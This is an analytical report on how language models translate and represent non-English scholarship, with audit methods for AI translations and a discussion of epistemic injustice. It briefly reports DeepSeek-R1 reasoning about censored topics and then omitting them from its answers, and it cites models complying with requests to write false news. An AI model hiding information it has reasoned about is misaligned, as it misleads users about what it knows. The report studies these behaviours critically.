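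State censorship can affect models that the state doesn't control. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, who found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in the simplified characters used in mainland China. The effect disappeared with traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Training text is the most likely cause, since a censored internet has less material on banned subjects. An English-speaking reader who asks in the local language to escape Anglophone framing may therefore get the government's version of events instead of local scholarship.

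In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for soft censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that newer ones have replaced. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers collected 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article, asked the model in Chinese to comment on each, and compared its reasoning with its answer.

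Only 12 topics got no answer from DeepSeek-R1. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the final answer contained none. Neither problem occurred with 20 less sensitive topics, such as the Nord Stream pipeline leak. Many of the affected topics involved criticism of China's leaders or calls for collective action. A reader who saw only a fluent answer about something else might think the model had misunderstood the question.

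Historical topics were among the most affected. About a quarter triggered one of the two problems, but there were only 19 such topics, so that is roughly five cases. Counting keywords is also a crude test, because it might fail an answer that discussed the Tiananmen massacre as "the events of that June" and would pass one that named the massacre and then justified it.

Qiu and colleagues also report traces of propaganda, because words common in the official *People's Daily*, such as "innovation" and "enhance", appeared in the answers more often than expected. But those words are also common in corporate brochures, so the mismatches between reasoning and answer are much better evidence. The researchers didn't ask in English, so English speakers may have received different answers.

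### When answers agree across languages

Some models answer much more consistently across languages than others. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, and Mistral Large on 50.0%. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German but on 82% in Romansh, not counting the many Romansh questions it refused to answer.

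GPT-5.4's score shows that a model can keep the same position when the language changes. But the test had no English version, its proposals concerned current policy, and the models could answer only yes or no. GPT-5.4's German votes also matched the real results 97.9% of the time, so it may have memorized how the Swiss voted. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the results for referendums held after the models' release, but few of these were available to test.

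A model's answers can also be consistent across languages because it tends to give the same answer to every question. Grok voted no on at least 83% of the proposals in every language, and its answers agreed across languages 83.3% of the time. A model that voted no on everything would score 100% for consistency, regardless of the proposals' content.

The best evidence that models agree about history across languages comes from Songhori's *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026). Following a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, Songhori asked four models to rate the power of the state and of civil society in each decade of a country's past, from 0 to 10. For France, China, Iran, Chile and Lebanon, he repeated the questions in the country's main language. The models' average ratings in the local languages typically differed from the English ones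 by about half a point or less, and rose and fell at nearly the same times.

The models often reasoned in English even when the instructions were in another language, so they may have drawn on much the same English-language knowledge each time. Songhori warns that his results don't rule out a shared bias. Numerical ratings also hide differences in interpretation. Two historians could both give the Iranian state an 8 for the 1980s, even if one thought the revolution had freed the country and the other thought it had created a new tyranny.

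Differences between languages are easier to see in longer texts. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compares what 11 models wrote in 16 languages about 14 topics, including democracy, immigration and nationalism. Each model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote neutrally about the topic. The researchers measured where the neutral texts fell between the two one-sided ones. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, and it mattered more than the model on all 14 topics. The effect appeared in every model, including a small version of GPT-5.4.

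This is consistent with Barmettler's result, because a model can cast the same vote in every language and still describe the proposal more warmly in some of them. Similarly, ChatGPT gave Smirnov the same facts in Russian and Ukrainian but judged them differently. Switching to another company's chatbot is unlikely to remove such differences.

Rewording the question may change the answer even more. Systematic variation was only 12% of the total, and Amayuelas and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the wording of individual requests. Replacing one word with a near-synonym moved the neutral texts by 0.163 units on their scale, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. They used only one translation of each request, so part of the language effect may come from the wording.

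Agreement across languages is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose the Braga historian is right that the villagers owned the baldios, and someone asks a model in Portuguese and in English who owned them. In England, a common usually had an owner, often the lord of the manor, and other people had rights to use it. A model that applied this pattern to Portugal would get the ownership wrong, and could do so in both languages.

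| What the model draws on | Answer in Portuguese | Answer in English | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese research, in both languages | The villagers owned the land | The villagers owned the land | Yes |
| The English pattern, in both languages | The villagers could use land that someone else owned | The villagers could use land that someone else owned | Yes |
| Portuguese research, but only in Portuguese | The villagers owned the land | The villagers could use land that someone else owned | No |
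| The dictatorship's account, but only in Portuguese | The land was waste that the state could plant | The villagers owned the land | No |

Comparing the two answers would reveal both disagreements, but it wouldn't show which answer was right. If the answers agreed, the comparison couldn't show whether they were accurate or whether the model was repeating an English assumption in Portuguese. Guey and colleagues cite earlier research in which models defaulted to Western reference points even when prompted in other languages, so this kind of false agreement is plausible.

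Insulin may be an example of this. Frederick Banting, the Canadian who shared a Nobel Prize for its discovery, appeared in at least 99% of the models' answers in every language. His Romanian rival, Nicolae Paulescu, appeared in 68% of answers in Romanian and 69% of answers in other languages, so asking in Romanian made no apparent difference. Two of the three insulin questions in each language mentioned Paulescu, which suggests that he appeared much less often in answers to the question that didn't. Insulin also had the highest erasure rate of the 21 disputes, at 23.6%.

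This consistency might reflect sound history, since Banting's team in Toronto was the first to treat patients successfully. It might also mean that the English-language account has displaced the Romanian one, even for people who ask in Romanian. Paulescu published his work on a pancreatic extract in 1921, before the Toronto team treated anyone. Deciding how much credit he deserves requires reading that work, and asking the question in more languages is no substitute.

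## Testing an English version for reframing

A bilingual reader can easily miss reframing when comparing an English version with its source sentence by sentence. A stronger test is to list what the English must preserve and then check the English version for each item.

### From a list of distinctions to a set of codes

The person running the test, here called the auditor, starts by choosing works, and difficult ones are more informative. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician, and found that quality fell as the technical vocabulary became rarer. The models translated common terms such as *krasis* ("mixture") adequately. A model might therefore translate an article in everyday Portuguese accurately but badly mistranslate one on forestry law.

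A sample of difficult texts exaggerates how often models fail. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three models translate 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. A panel of other AI models labeled 3,000 of the 46,479 translations, a sample that deliberately included many likely to contain errors. The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but Metzger estimates that only 2.9% of all the translations had them. An auditor who picks hard articles can fairly compare two translators on them, but can't use them to estimate how often AI distorts Portuguese scholarship in general. It is also better to choose works with no published English translation, since a published translation may have been in a model's training data.

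Next, at least two specialists who read Portuguese work separately to list the locally important distinctions in each article. They finish their lists before seeing any English version, and nobody changes the lists afterward. If they saw the AI's output first, they would tend to list whatever it got wrong, which would bias the test against it, or a fluent translation might keep them from noticing omissions. For each distinction, they quote the Portuguese, explain why the argument needs it, and write down what an English reader must be able to learn. The six-point checklist for a faithful version can remind them to include the author's stance and the scholars she is answering as well as her terms. If the test includes a 200-word summary, they also mark the few distinctions that even a summary should preserve.

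The auditor then turns off web search and produces the AI versions with a request an ordinary reader would make, such as "Translate this article into English". The records should include the model, the date, the prompt and how much text the model received at a time. Kleidermacher and Zou gave GPT-4o their articles in sections because it sometimes cut longer passages short. This is probably why two of the researchers who read the translations noticed that terms changed from one part to another. The results should also include failed outputs. One of Metzger's models twice copied out the Pali instead of translating it, and Metzger kept both copies in the data as failed translations.

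A professional translator also translates the articles, with the same instructions about who will read them. Two bilingual coders, who don't know which version is which, then give each distinction one of four codes. Suppose an article says that a *vizinho* could graze animals on the baldio and a *morador* could not.

| Code | What the coder finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Separate English terms, used consistently | "Householders could graze animals there, but other residents could not." |
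| Explained | One English term, with a phrase or note that gives the difference | "Villagers (only those with full household rights) could graze animals there." |
| Merged | One English term for both, with no explanation | "Villagers could graze animals there." |
| Dropped | The point is missing | "Animals grazed there." |

The first two codes count as preserving the distinction and the last two as losing it. Coders should separately record anything the translator has added, such as a contrast between "safety" and "security" where the Chinese has one word, because a list of the author's distinctions won't include it.

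### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests five articles about the baldios and the specialists list ten distinctions in each. The figures in this example are invented.

Before comparing the versions, the auditor checks whether the coders agree. The first coder finds that the AI version preserves 36 of the 50 distinctions, the second finds 37, and they reach the same verdict on 45. Agreement of 90% sounds impressive, but two people who both say "preserved" most of the time will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

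κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the coders assigned their verdicts at random but in the same proportions, both would say "preserved" with probability 36/50 × 37/50 = 0.533 and "lost" with probability 14/50 × 13/50 = 0.073. Chance agreement is therefore 0.606, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or about 0.75, which means the coders achieved about three quarters of the agreement possible beyond chance.

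A third specialist then settles the five disagreements, still without knowing who produced which version. If a model does any of the coding, it shouldn't code its own output, a rule that Guey and colleagues followed in their study of disputed inventions. Suppose the final results are these:

| | AI version preserves it | AI version loses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human version preserves it | 34 | 10 | 44 |
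| Human version loses it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

The human version preserves 88% of the distinctions and the AI version 72%. To see whether the gap could be luck, the auditor can use the *exact McNemar test*, which ignores the 38 distinctions on which the versions did equally well or badly. That leaves 12. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 12 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2:

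p = 2 × [C(12,0) + C(12,1) + C(12,2)] / 2¹² = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 ≈ 0.04

C(12,*k*) is the number of ways exactly *k* of the 12 tosses can favor the AI, and 2¹² is the number of possible sequences. Doubling the result allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. The p-value of 0.04 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it would rise to 0.065 if the coders decided that the AI version also preserved just one of the ten distinctions they had credited only to the human version.

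The human version also lost six distinctions, two of which the AI preserved. Published translations can lose far more. *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (Zhang, Beard and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the standard English translation of Mo Yan's novel *Red Sorghum*, which leaves out about 13% of the Chinese text. According to that research, 70% of English readers didn't realize anything was missing. Coders should therefore check both versions against the specialists' list, not the AI version against the human one.

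The comparison so far measures loss in general. To look for losses specific to English, the auditor has the same model translate the articles into a third language, such as Spanish, and coders check that version against the same list. Suppose that 10 of the 14 losses in the AI's English version recur in Spanish. At most four are then specific to the English version, and even those may be accidents that wouldn't recur if the model translated the articles again. The auditor should also count the distinctions that the Spanish version loses and the English one preserves. If there are four of those as well, the Spanish version has lost just as many distinctions as the English one.

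Spanish is an easy test for a model translating from Portuguese, because the model can often preserve a distinction by using a closely related word. A more distant language, such as German, would be a useful second control. A loss that recurs in Spanish could still reflect the influence of English in the model's training. Before counting the remaining four losses as Anglophone framing, the coders need to check what replaced each distinction. "Commoners", a category from English land law, would be evidence of such framing, but a vague word like "people" would not.

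### Why fifty distinctions are fewer than they look

The McNemar test treats the 12 results as independent, but distinctions from one article usually aren't. Suppose five of the ten that only the human preserved depend on the difference between *vizinho* and *morador*: who could graze animals, who signed the petition, who spoke at village meetings, who received compensation and who left. If the AI wrote "villager" throughout, it lost all five through one word choice. Counting them as one result would reduce the split to 6 to 2 and raise p to 0.29, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

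A rough correction is to divide the number of distinctions by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of distinctions per article and ρ is the similarity of results within an article, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten distinctions per article and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 50 distinctions then carry about as much information as 50 / 2.8, or 18, independent ones.

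Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, had a similar problem when they gave three models two sets of test questions, each in the original English and in English back-translated from Chinese. Of the six comparisons, the models scored higher on the original wording in five and tied in one. Treating the five as independent coin tosses would give a p-value of 0.03, but they weren't independent because the models had answered the same questions. Lin and colleagues therefore used a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the questions at random and keeps all the models' answers to each question together. The original wording had an advantage of 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4. When they left out one model that often failed to give a usable answer, the interval included zero.

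An auditor can resample whole articles in the same way, but five are too few for this to work well. A simpler test would count the articles in which the human version did better. Even if it did better in all five, p would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. So adding articles helps more than listing more distinctions in the same five.

### Questions and answers

Specialists who can do this work are scarce, so researchers have looked for tests that a computer can run. In one, by Kleidermacher and Zou, GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about an article and then answered them from a translation alone. Every question included the option "I don't know". To make sure that the answers came from the translation, the researchers used only articles for which GPT-4o had chosen that option on every question before seeing the translation.

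Average scores ranged from 91.7% for Tamil to 98.0% for Swedish. The overall average was 95.9%, and it was 95.1% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o testing itself.

The test is good at detecting missing text. In a larger comparison, translations by Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, averaged 86.6%, against 95.5% for GPT-4o's, probably because 70% of Qwen2.5's translations lacked at least one equation, table or formula. But complete translations score so close to the originals that the test has little room to detect subtler changes. When Kleidermacher and Zou left the questions in English instead of translating them, the average rose to 97.2%, almost the same as the 97.3% for the originals.

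The researchers who read translations of their own papers noticed problems that did not show up in the scores. Fourteen of the 15 said that the translation conveyed the original information with few or no issues. But 13 complained of unnatural language or poorly handled technical terms, and a third of the researchers would have left some terms in English. Kleidermacher and Zou call translating such terms *over-translation*. One example was the Spanish word *brecha* for an energy "gap", which many Spanish-speaking scientists call a *gap*.

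Kleidermacher and Zou then showed GPT-4o a sample translation that left such terms in English and had it translate excerpts from five of the papers in the same way. Three of the five authors preferred the new version, and two preferred the full translation. These preferences may not hold for translation into English, because scientists who work in other languages often use English terms, but few English readers know a word like *baldio*.

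The test could detect reframing if its questions came from the specialists' list. GPT-4o's questions had to cover each article's results, figures and tables. A question of that kind, such as "When did the Forest Service close the baldio?", would get the same answer from almost any English version. "Could a *morador* graze animals there?" would reveal the distinction being tested. A better question is "Who in the village could graze animals there?", with the options "everyone", "only some residents" and "the text doesn't say". A reader of a version that merged the two terms would probably answer "everyone". The specialists would determine the correct answers from the Portuguese text, and either a person or a model could take the test.

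### What back-translation can miss

Back-translation appeals to people who can read only one of the two languages. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of translated manuals for farm machinery, summarizes earlier research on how well it works. In a study with physicians, back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did. But in a study of 52 people using machine translation, back-translation made them more confident without improving their translations.

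A faulty English version can produce a perfect back-translation. Suppose a model translates *baldio* as "common land", and English readers imagine land that belongs to a lord of the manor. If the article is about the hills of northern Portugal, a model translating it back into Portuguese will probably turn "common land" into *baldio*, the usual Portuguese word for it. The back-translation then matches the original, even though English readers never learned that the villagers owned the land.

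Translating the English back into Portuguese can also restore a distinction that the English version lost. If the English reads "the villagers, who held the grazing rights, signed the petition", a model trained on some Portuguese history may translate "villagers" as *vizinhos* because of the reference to grazing rights. The correct word then comes from the model's training and not from the English version.

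Forced splits are even harder to detect. Chinese uses 安全 for both safety and security, so "railway safety" and "railway security" are both likely to translate back to 铁路安全. The back-translation is correct either way, so it can't show that the translator chose between two meanings.

When asked to translate an English version back, a model may sometimes reproduce the original text instead of translating the English. In *The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation*, Li and Brom (2025) used several models and translation tools to translate Chinese texts into English and back. They scored the results with the overlap measure BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For the lyrics of a Chinese pop song, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.7602, far above every other company's system. When Li and Brom gave DeepSeek-V3 its own English version separately and asked for a Chinese translation, it scored 0.2849.

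Li and Brom attribute the higher score to memorization or internal matching, and see a form of "quasi-self-awareness" in such behavior. A simpler explanation is that the model still had access to the original Chinese when it translated the English back. If it had relied only on memory of the song from its training, it should have recognized the song the second time too. In either case, we can learn little about the English version from the high score.

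Li and Brom's material also includes 89 abstracts of Chinese chemistry papers. For the one they discuss in detail, Sogou, a conventional translation tool, had the highest score, 0.52, compared with 0.37 for Claude 3.7 and 0.30 for GPT-4.5. But Sogou's English refers to "the quality and efficiency of applied chemical calculation dose", while Claude's has "the quality and efficiency of chemical dosage calculations". A clumsy word-for-word translation is easy to translate back into Chinese, so a score based on matching words can favor the version that would be hardest for an English reader to understand.

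Some evidence suggests that current models are less likely to repair a text when translating it back into English than critics assume. For *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent 200 English texts, including 20 humanities abstracts, through chains of four other languages and back into English. Stronger models often preserved an awkward phrase from an earlier step instead of correcting it. The results for six model versions also had a rank correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings of those models.

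This supports using back-translation to rank models, but not to certify a particular translation. Skorobogat and colleagues say that a correct round trip doesn't prove the intermediate versions were correct. Awkwardness is also visible in the text, so a model can carry it over, but a sentence that uses "villagers" for both groups reads well and contains no sign that anything is missing.

Scores from different languages are not directly comparable either. In *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty*, Kulkarni, Latheef and colleagues translated English texts into eight languages and back, then tested how well software could extract findings from radiology reports or retrieve the right texts. Performance fell more for languages that the US State Department rates as harder for English speakers to learn, with a rank correlation of at least 0.83. Five of the languages were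 European and three Asian, so the pattern may partly reflect that divide. If the pattern also holds for translation into English, an article in Chinese will probably lose more on a round trip than one in Portuguese, even if the model treats both equally well. Most of the loss came in the first few round trips, so repeating the process many times would add little.

A back-translation that differs from the original is also hard to interpret. *SemMT* (2020), a paper on testing translation software, points out that either translation step may have caused the difference. A model might turn a correct "householder" into the wrong Portuguese word. The method is most useful for finding passages that a bilingual reader should check. A different model should do the return translation in a new conversation, without access to the original. Metzger followed much the same approach and also told the model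 not to reconstruct the source text.

Even then, back-translation added little in Metzger's test. Metzger found 139 of the major errors by using it to choose which fifth of the 3,000 translations to review. A simpler score combined how unusual the Pali was with how much one model's translation differed from the other two. Using that score instead, Metzger found 147 major errors, including 128 of the same ones.

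### Similarity scores

Many automatic methods compare texts as Wan compared translations of Confucian concepts, by converting each one into a list of numbers, or vector. *Cosine similarity* then measures how closely two vectors, A and B, point in the same direction:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

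Zhang and colleagues used this measure to compare machine translations of Chinese novels and news articles with published English versions. The comparison can't detect what both versions lose. In the worked example, an AI version would get no penalty for the four distinctions that the human translator also lost, and it might get a lower score for preserving the two that only the human lost.

Comparing an original with its back-translation requires no human translation, but a high similarity score can still hide changes. *Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs* (2026) tested this with 483 short descriptions and stories by native Russian speakers. GPT-4o mini translated them into English and back. The average similarity between a text and its back-translation was 0.922, which suggests little had changed.

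The study then identified the 20 other texts most similar to each original, and did the same for each back-translation. It divided the number of texts on both lists by the number on at least one, a measure called *Jaccard similarity*. At the median of 0.429, 12 of the 20 neighbors stayed the same and eight changed (12 / 28 = 0.429). Translation had therefore changed which texts were most similar to one another, even though each back-translation still closely resembled its original.

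English may not have caused this. The study didn't send the texts through any other language, and rewording them in Russian might have changed just as many neighbors. Its results for Lingala, a language of Central Africa, were far worse, with similarity averaging 0.329. But the one "Lingala" back-translation the paper prints is in Spanish, so some of the low scores may only reflect the model's output being in the wrong language.

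Neighbors could still help detect reframing in scholarship. If the original baldio article most resembled studies of land ownership, and its English version most resembled studies of forestry, that would suggest a shift of emphasis that might not show in a single similarity score. The auditor would need a collection of articles with both Portuguese and English versions, and a translation through a third language as a control.

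### AI judges

A language model can also score a translation by comparing it with the source text. In Metzger's study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored translations from 0 to 100 without seeing a human translation. The probability that a randomly chosen translation with a major error got a worse score than one without was 0.970, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The worst-scoring tenth of the translations contained 81.6% of the major errors.

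The same three models had also decided which translations contained major errors, though they had a published English translation to help them. The 0.970 is therefore partly a measure of how consistent they were. A fairer test used 500 translations labeled by Metzger, who has formal training in Pali. On these, the judges scored 0.924, much better than any other automatic method in the study. Judges that were no stronger than the models they were judging scored only 0.789.

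The AI panel was also stricter than Metzger, labeling 213 of the 500 translations as valid, compared with Metzger's 310. They agreed on 72.4% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.559, well below the 0.75 in the worked example. Metzger was the only human judge, so some of the disagreement may reflect one person's taste.

These results make strong AI judges a good way to find mistranslations, but the judges may miss reframing. Metzger rightly told the panel to accept any valid variation, and a reframed sentence may look like one. The passages also averaged only about 47 words of Pali, and a judge that sees one short passage at a time can't detect that "villager" translates *vizinho* on page 3 and *morador* on page 9.

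AI judges may also favor machine translation over human translation. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) found that all the models it tested tended to prefer machine-translated sentences, even some with obviously unnatural wording. If larger models share this preference when they judge English, they could underrate a human translation that preserves a distinction with unusual wording.

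An auditor can test a judge for this bias with a method from *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026). The judge compares a human-written text with a machine-generated variant twice, with the order reversed the second time. The auditor discards the pairs on which the judge picks a different text the second time, then calculates how often it chose the machine version in the rest. If a judge is consistent on 80 pairs out of 100 and chooses the machine version in 60 of those 80, the rate is 75%. If the texts are equally good, a rate that high suggests bias.

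A judge given the whole article and the specialists' list might be able to code distinctions as kept, explained, merged or dropped. The auditor should first test it on a sample that the human coders have already coded, and calculate kappa between its codes and theirs.

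## When a distortion wrongs authors or readers

An auditor can count the distinctions that an English version loses, but can't tell from the count whether the losses wrong anyone. If a chatbot merges *vizinho* and *morador* because its user pasted in only half of the baldio article, the user can correct the mistake by pasting in the rest. Philosophers use *epistemic injustice* for something more serious, a wrong done to people as knowers, for example when others unfairly discount what they say or lack the concepts to understand it.

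### Doubted, misunderstood or ignored

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the British philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) notes that listeners have to judge quickly how far to believe a speaker, and use stereotypes as shortcuts. Some stereotypes are reliable, but if one contains a prejudice against the speaker, the listener believes her less than she deserves. Fricker calls this *testimonial injustice*. It wrongs the speaker, and the listener may also miss out on some knowledge. In Fricker's example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, a man dismisses a woman's correct suspicion of murder as "female intuition". A speaker's accent can also lower her credibility.

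If a chatbot translates the Braga historian word for word, her cautious formulas become "it is perhaps to be admitted that", and a reviewer in London may decide that she is a muddled thinker. So far this is only bad luck, because anyone might doubt an author who seems to write like that. It becomes testimonial injustice if the reviewer doubts her more because she is Portuguese. One test would be to show him the same prose under the name of an Oxford professor and see whether he still finds it muddled.

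Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, argues that such prejudice against non-native speakers pervades English-speaking academia. She imagines a Spanish-speaking academic whose English-speaking colleagues dismiss his work, although people in Spain take him seriously. Catala doesn't consider him oppressed, since the bias doesn't affect the rest of his life, but he could still miss out on a job, funding or publications because of it.

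Fricker's other kind is *hermeneutical injustice*, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts makes it unfairly hard for some people to make sense of their experience. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a woman who experienced it had no adequate way to describe it, and others might call it harmless flirting. The gap was unjust because women had too little influence on the concepts everyone used.

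The villagers in the baldio article might write in a petition, "They have taken our baldio." An English reader who assumes that every common has a landlord will think they are complaining about lost grazing, when they are describing the theft of their land. The villagers can explain their loss in Portuguese, but not to this reader. Some missing concepts wrong nobody, as when English has no word for a Portuguese dish. The baldio case is more serious because the concept concerns something that people suffered, and because upland farmers under a dictatorship had little chance to influence how English speakers think about land.

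In *A Cautionary Tale*, the American philosopher Kristie Dotson (2012) added *contributory injustice*, in which, as Catala explains, a marginalized group has a concept for its experience but dominant groups refuse to adopt it. Suppose the historian adds a note to the English version explaining that the villagers owned the baldios. An editor deletes the note and writes "common" throughout, reasoning that readers already know what a common is. English readers could have learned the concept, but the editor has decided for them. If other editors do the same, the historian can't change how her field understands common land, however well she explains it.

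A better translation can supply a missing concept, but it can't make a prejudiced reviewer fair or an editor willing to learn.

### Can a model be unjust?

An AI model may have no prejudice in Fricker's sense, because it may not hold attitudes towards anyone. It can translate both *vizinho* and *morador* as "villager" without thinking less of the people either word describes.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) look for the injustice in how people build, use and trust generative AI systems. They distinguish four kinds of injustice. The examples in the last column are invented.

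| Kind | What happens | How it might affect the baldio article |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudices from its training text | A summary describes the villagers as backward people who resisted progress |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | Someone uses a model to discredit people | A political opponent orders a "translation" in which the historian defends arson |
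| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model lacks the cultural understanding to represent an experience | The English version turns the baldio into an English common |
| Access injustice | People get worse information because of who they are | A villager asking in Portuguese gets a poorer answer than an official asking in English |

Fricker describes a listener who unfairly gives a speaker too little credit. Kay and colleagues add that people may also give a machine too much credit, and believe its account over that of the people it describes. A historian who trusts a chatbot's smooth summary over villagers' own petition would be doing this, even if he had nothing against the villagers.

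Their evidence shows that each kind is possible, but not how common it is. For amplified injustice, they cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which GPT-3.5 complied with 80 of 100 requests to write false stories and GPT-4 with all 100. The testers asked for falsehoods, so the results measure compliance with instructions more than bias. For hermeneutical ignorance, they cite images generated by the program Midjourney in which Aztec warriors and Spanish conquistadors grin together for a group photograph.

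The evidence on access bears more directly on translation. Kay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kazenwadel and Steinert, who asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. Its average figures for a Turkish attack on alleged Kurdish militants were lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, they were lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. The count was lower in the attacker's language in both conflicts, which suggests that the differences were more than random error. However, GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

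The objection about prejudice therefore succeeds against the claim that a model itself commits testimonial injustice. In Fricker's account, the prejudice in testimonial injustice belongs to a listener, even though she allows that power can operate without anyone exercising it, as when members of a group don't vote although nobody is stopping them. The objection is much weaker against hermeneutical injustice, which comes from a gap in shared concepts and doesn't need a prejudiced person. It also doesn't excuse developers who learn from specialists that their model misrepresents a group and choose to do nothing. They would be acting much like the editor who deleted the note.

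Kay and colleagues add that an automatic test is not enough to determine whether an output is unjust, and that members of the affected group should help judge it. A bilingual coder can establish that an English version merged two terms, but people whose families lost land may know better what the merger conceals.

### Mollema's argument about erasure

The most ambitious claim in this debate is that AI could destroy the concepts it fails to represent. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, calls this *generative hermeneutical erasure* and describes it as the automation of epistemicide, the term that Bennett took from Santos. The argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

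1. Language models learn mostly from text by Western authors, and their answers reflect Western ways of thinking.
2. Models therefore explain things in Western concepts by default, even where a community has its own.
3. People take the answers to be objective, and rely on them more and more.
4. As a result, communities gradually stop using their own concepts and lose them.
5. Making a community lose its means of understanding the world wrongs its members as knowers.
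6. Generative AI therefore contributes to an epistemic injustice.

The first four premises are empirical, and the support for them gets weaker from one to the next. For the Western slant, Mollema cites a 2023 study by Atari and colleagues, who compared GPT's responses with psychological data from many countries. The responses were most like those of people in a group of countries that included the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany. When asked which two of three things belong together, such as bread, lettuce and an oven, GPT tended to pair them by category (bread and lettuce are both food), as people in those countries do. People elsewhere more often pair things by use (bread goes with the oven). This is good evidence about how an older model responded, but a model that sorts things in a Western way might still translate a foreign concept correctly.

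Mollema's evidence that models default to Western concepts is a small test he ran in July 2025. The Akan people, most of whom live in Ghana, explain human life with concepts such as *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" He reports that the answers didn't mention the Akan concepts.

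The result is unsurprising, since nothing in the questions pointed to Ghana, and a Ghanaian biology textbook would probably leave out *okra* too. A better test would put the questions in Twi, an Akan language, or have the user mention being Akan. Mollema accepts that ChatGPT can define the words, and objects only that it doesn't use them unprompted. A model translating an Akan philosopher's article, however, would have the word *okra* in the source text. It might still translate the word as "soul" and bring in Christian assumptions, but his test can't show whether it would.

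Mollema supports his premise that people trust chatbots' answers by arguing that chatbots are usually right about common topics and that most people prefer a quick, tidy answer to a long search. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements. He also gives no evidence that any community has lost a concept because of AI, and says only that Akan ways of understanding "may be suppressed and erased". Testing whether AI causes such losses would mean following a community's use of its concepts for years and comparing people who rely heavily on chatbots with people who don't.

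In one of Mollema's examples, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refused to say who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. This could keep Chinese people from learning about him, but the likely cause is state censorship, not the dominance of Western text.

Mollema considers the objection that cultures have too much in common for one to erase another; drivers everywhere, for example, know what "E" on a fuel gauge means. He replies that models reinforce what many cultures share and neglect what is rare, so a people would lose what sets it apart. This is a good answer, but it only explains how erasure could happen and leaves open whether it is happening.

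The moral premise also needs a qualification, since people sometimes give up a concept because they prefer another, which doesn't obviously wrong them. The loss is more likely to wrong them if they had no real choice, for example because the only tutor or search tool they could afford left out their way of thinking. Mollema gives good reason to study the danger and calls for empirical research himself, but "the automation of epistemicide" describes a possible future better than anything researchers have observed.

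### Author, reader and community

The same English version can harm the author, its readers and the community it describes in different ways. The historian may lose credit for her argument, or other scholars may cite her for a view she rejects. Being miscited is in one respect worse than being unknown, because she may have to spend time correcting the error.

English readers end up with false beliefs and may build further research on them. This is harmful, but it is seldom an epistemic injustice to the readers, since nobody is misinforming them out of prejudice against English speakers. They may have a different complaint if a company sold them the tool as reliable while knowing it wasn't.

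English versions begin to endanger Portuguese village communities when they return to Portugal, since an English text alone can't make villagers forget what a baldio is. A student in Braga might ask a chatbot about the baldios and get an answer in Portuguese that relies on an English summary. The summary may also enter the training text of later models, and Portuguese scholars who want to publish abroad may adopt its terms. Local communities still manage many baldios, so a consultant's report that described these communities as mere users of the land could weaken their position in a dispute with a wind-farm company. Where an AI system translates for English readers, Mollema's argument depends on English versions returning in this way, and how often they do is unknown.

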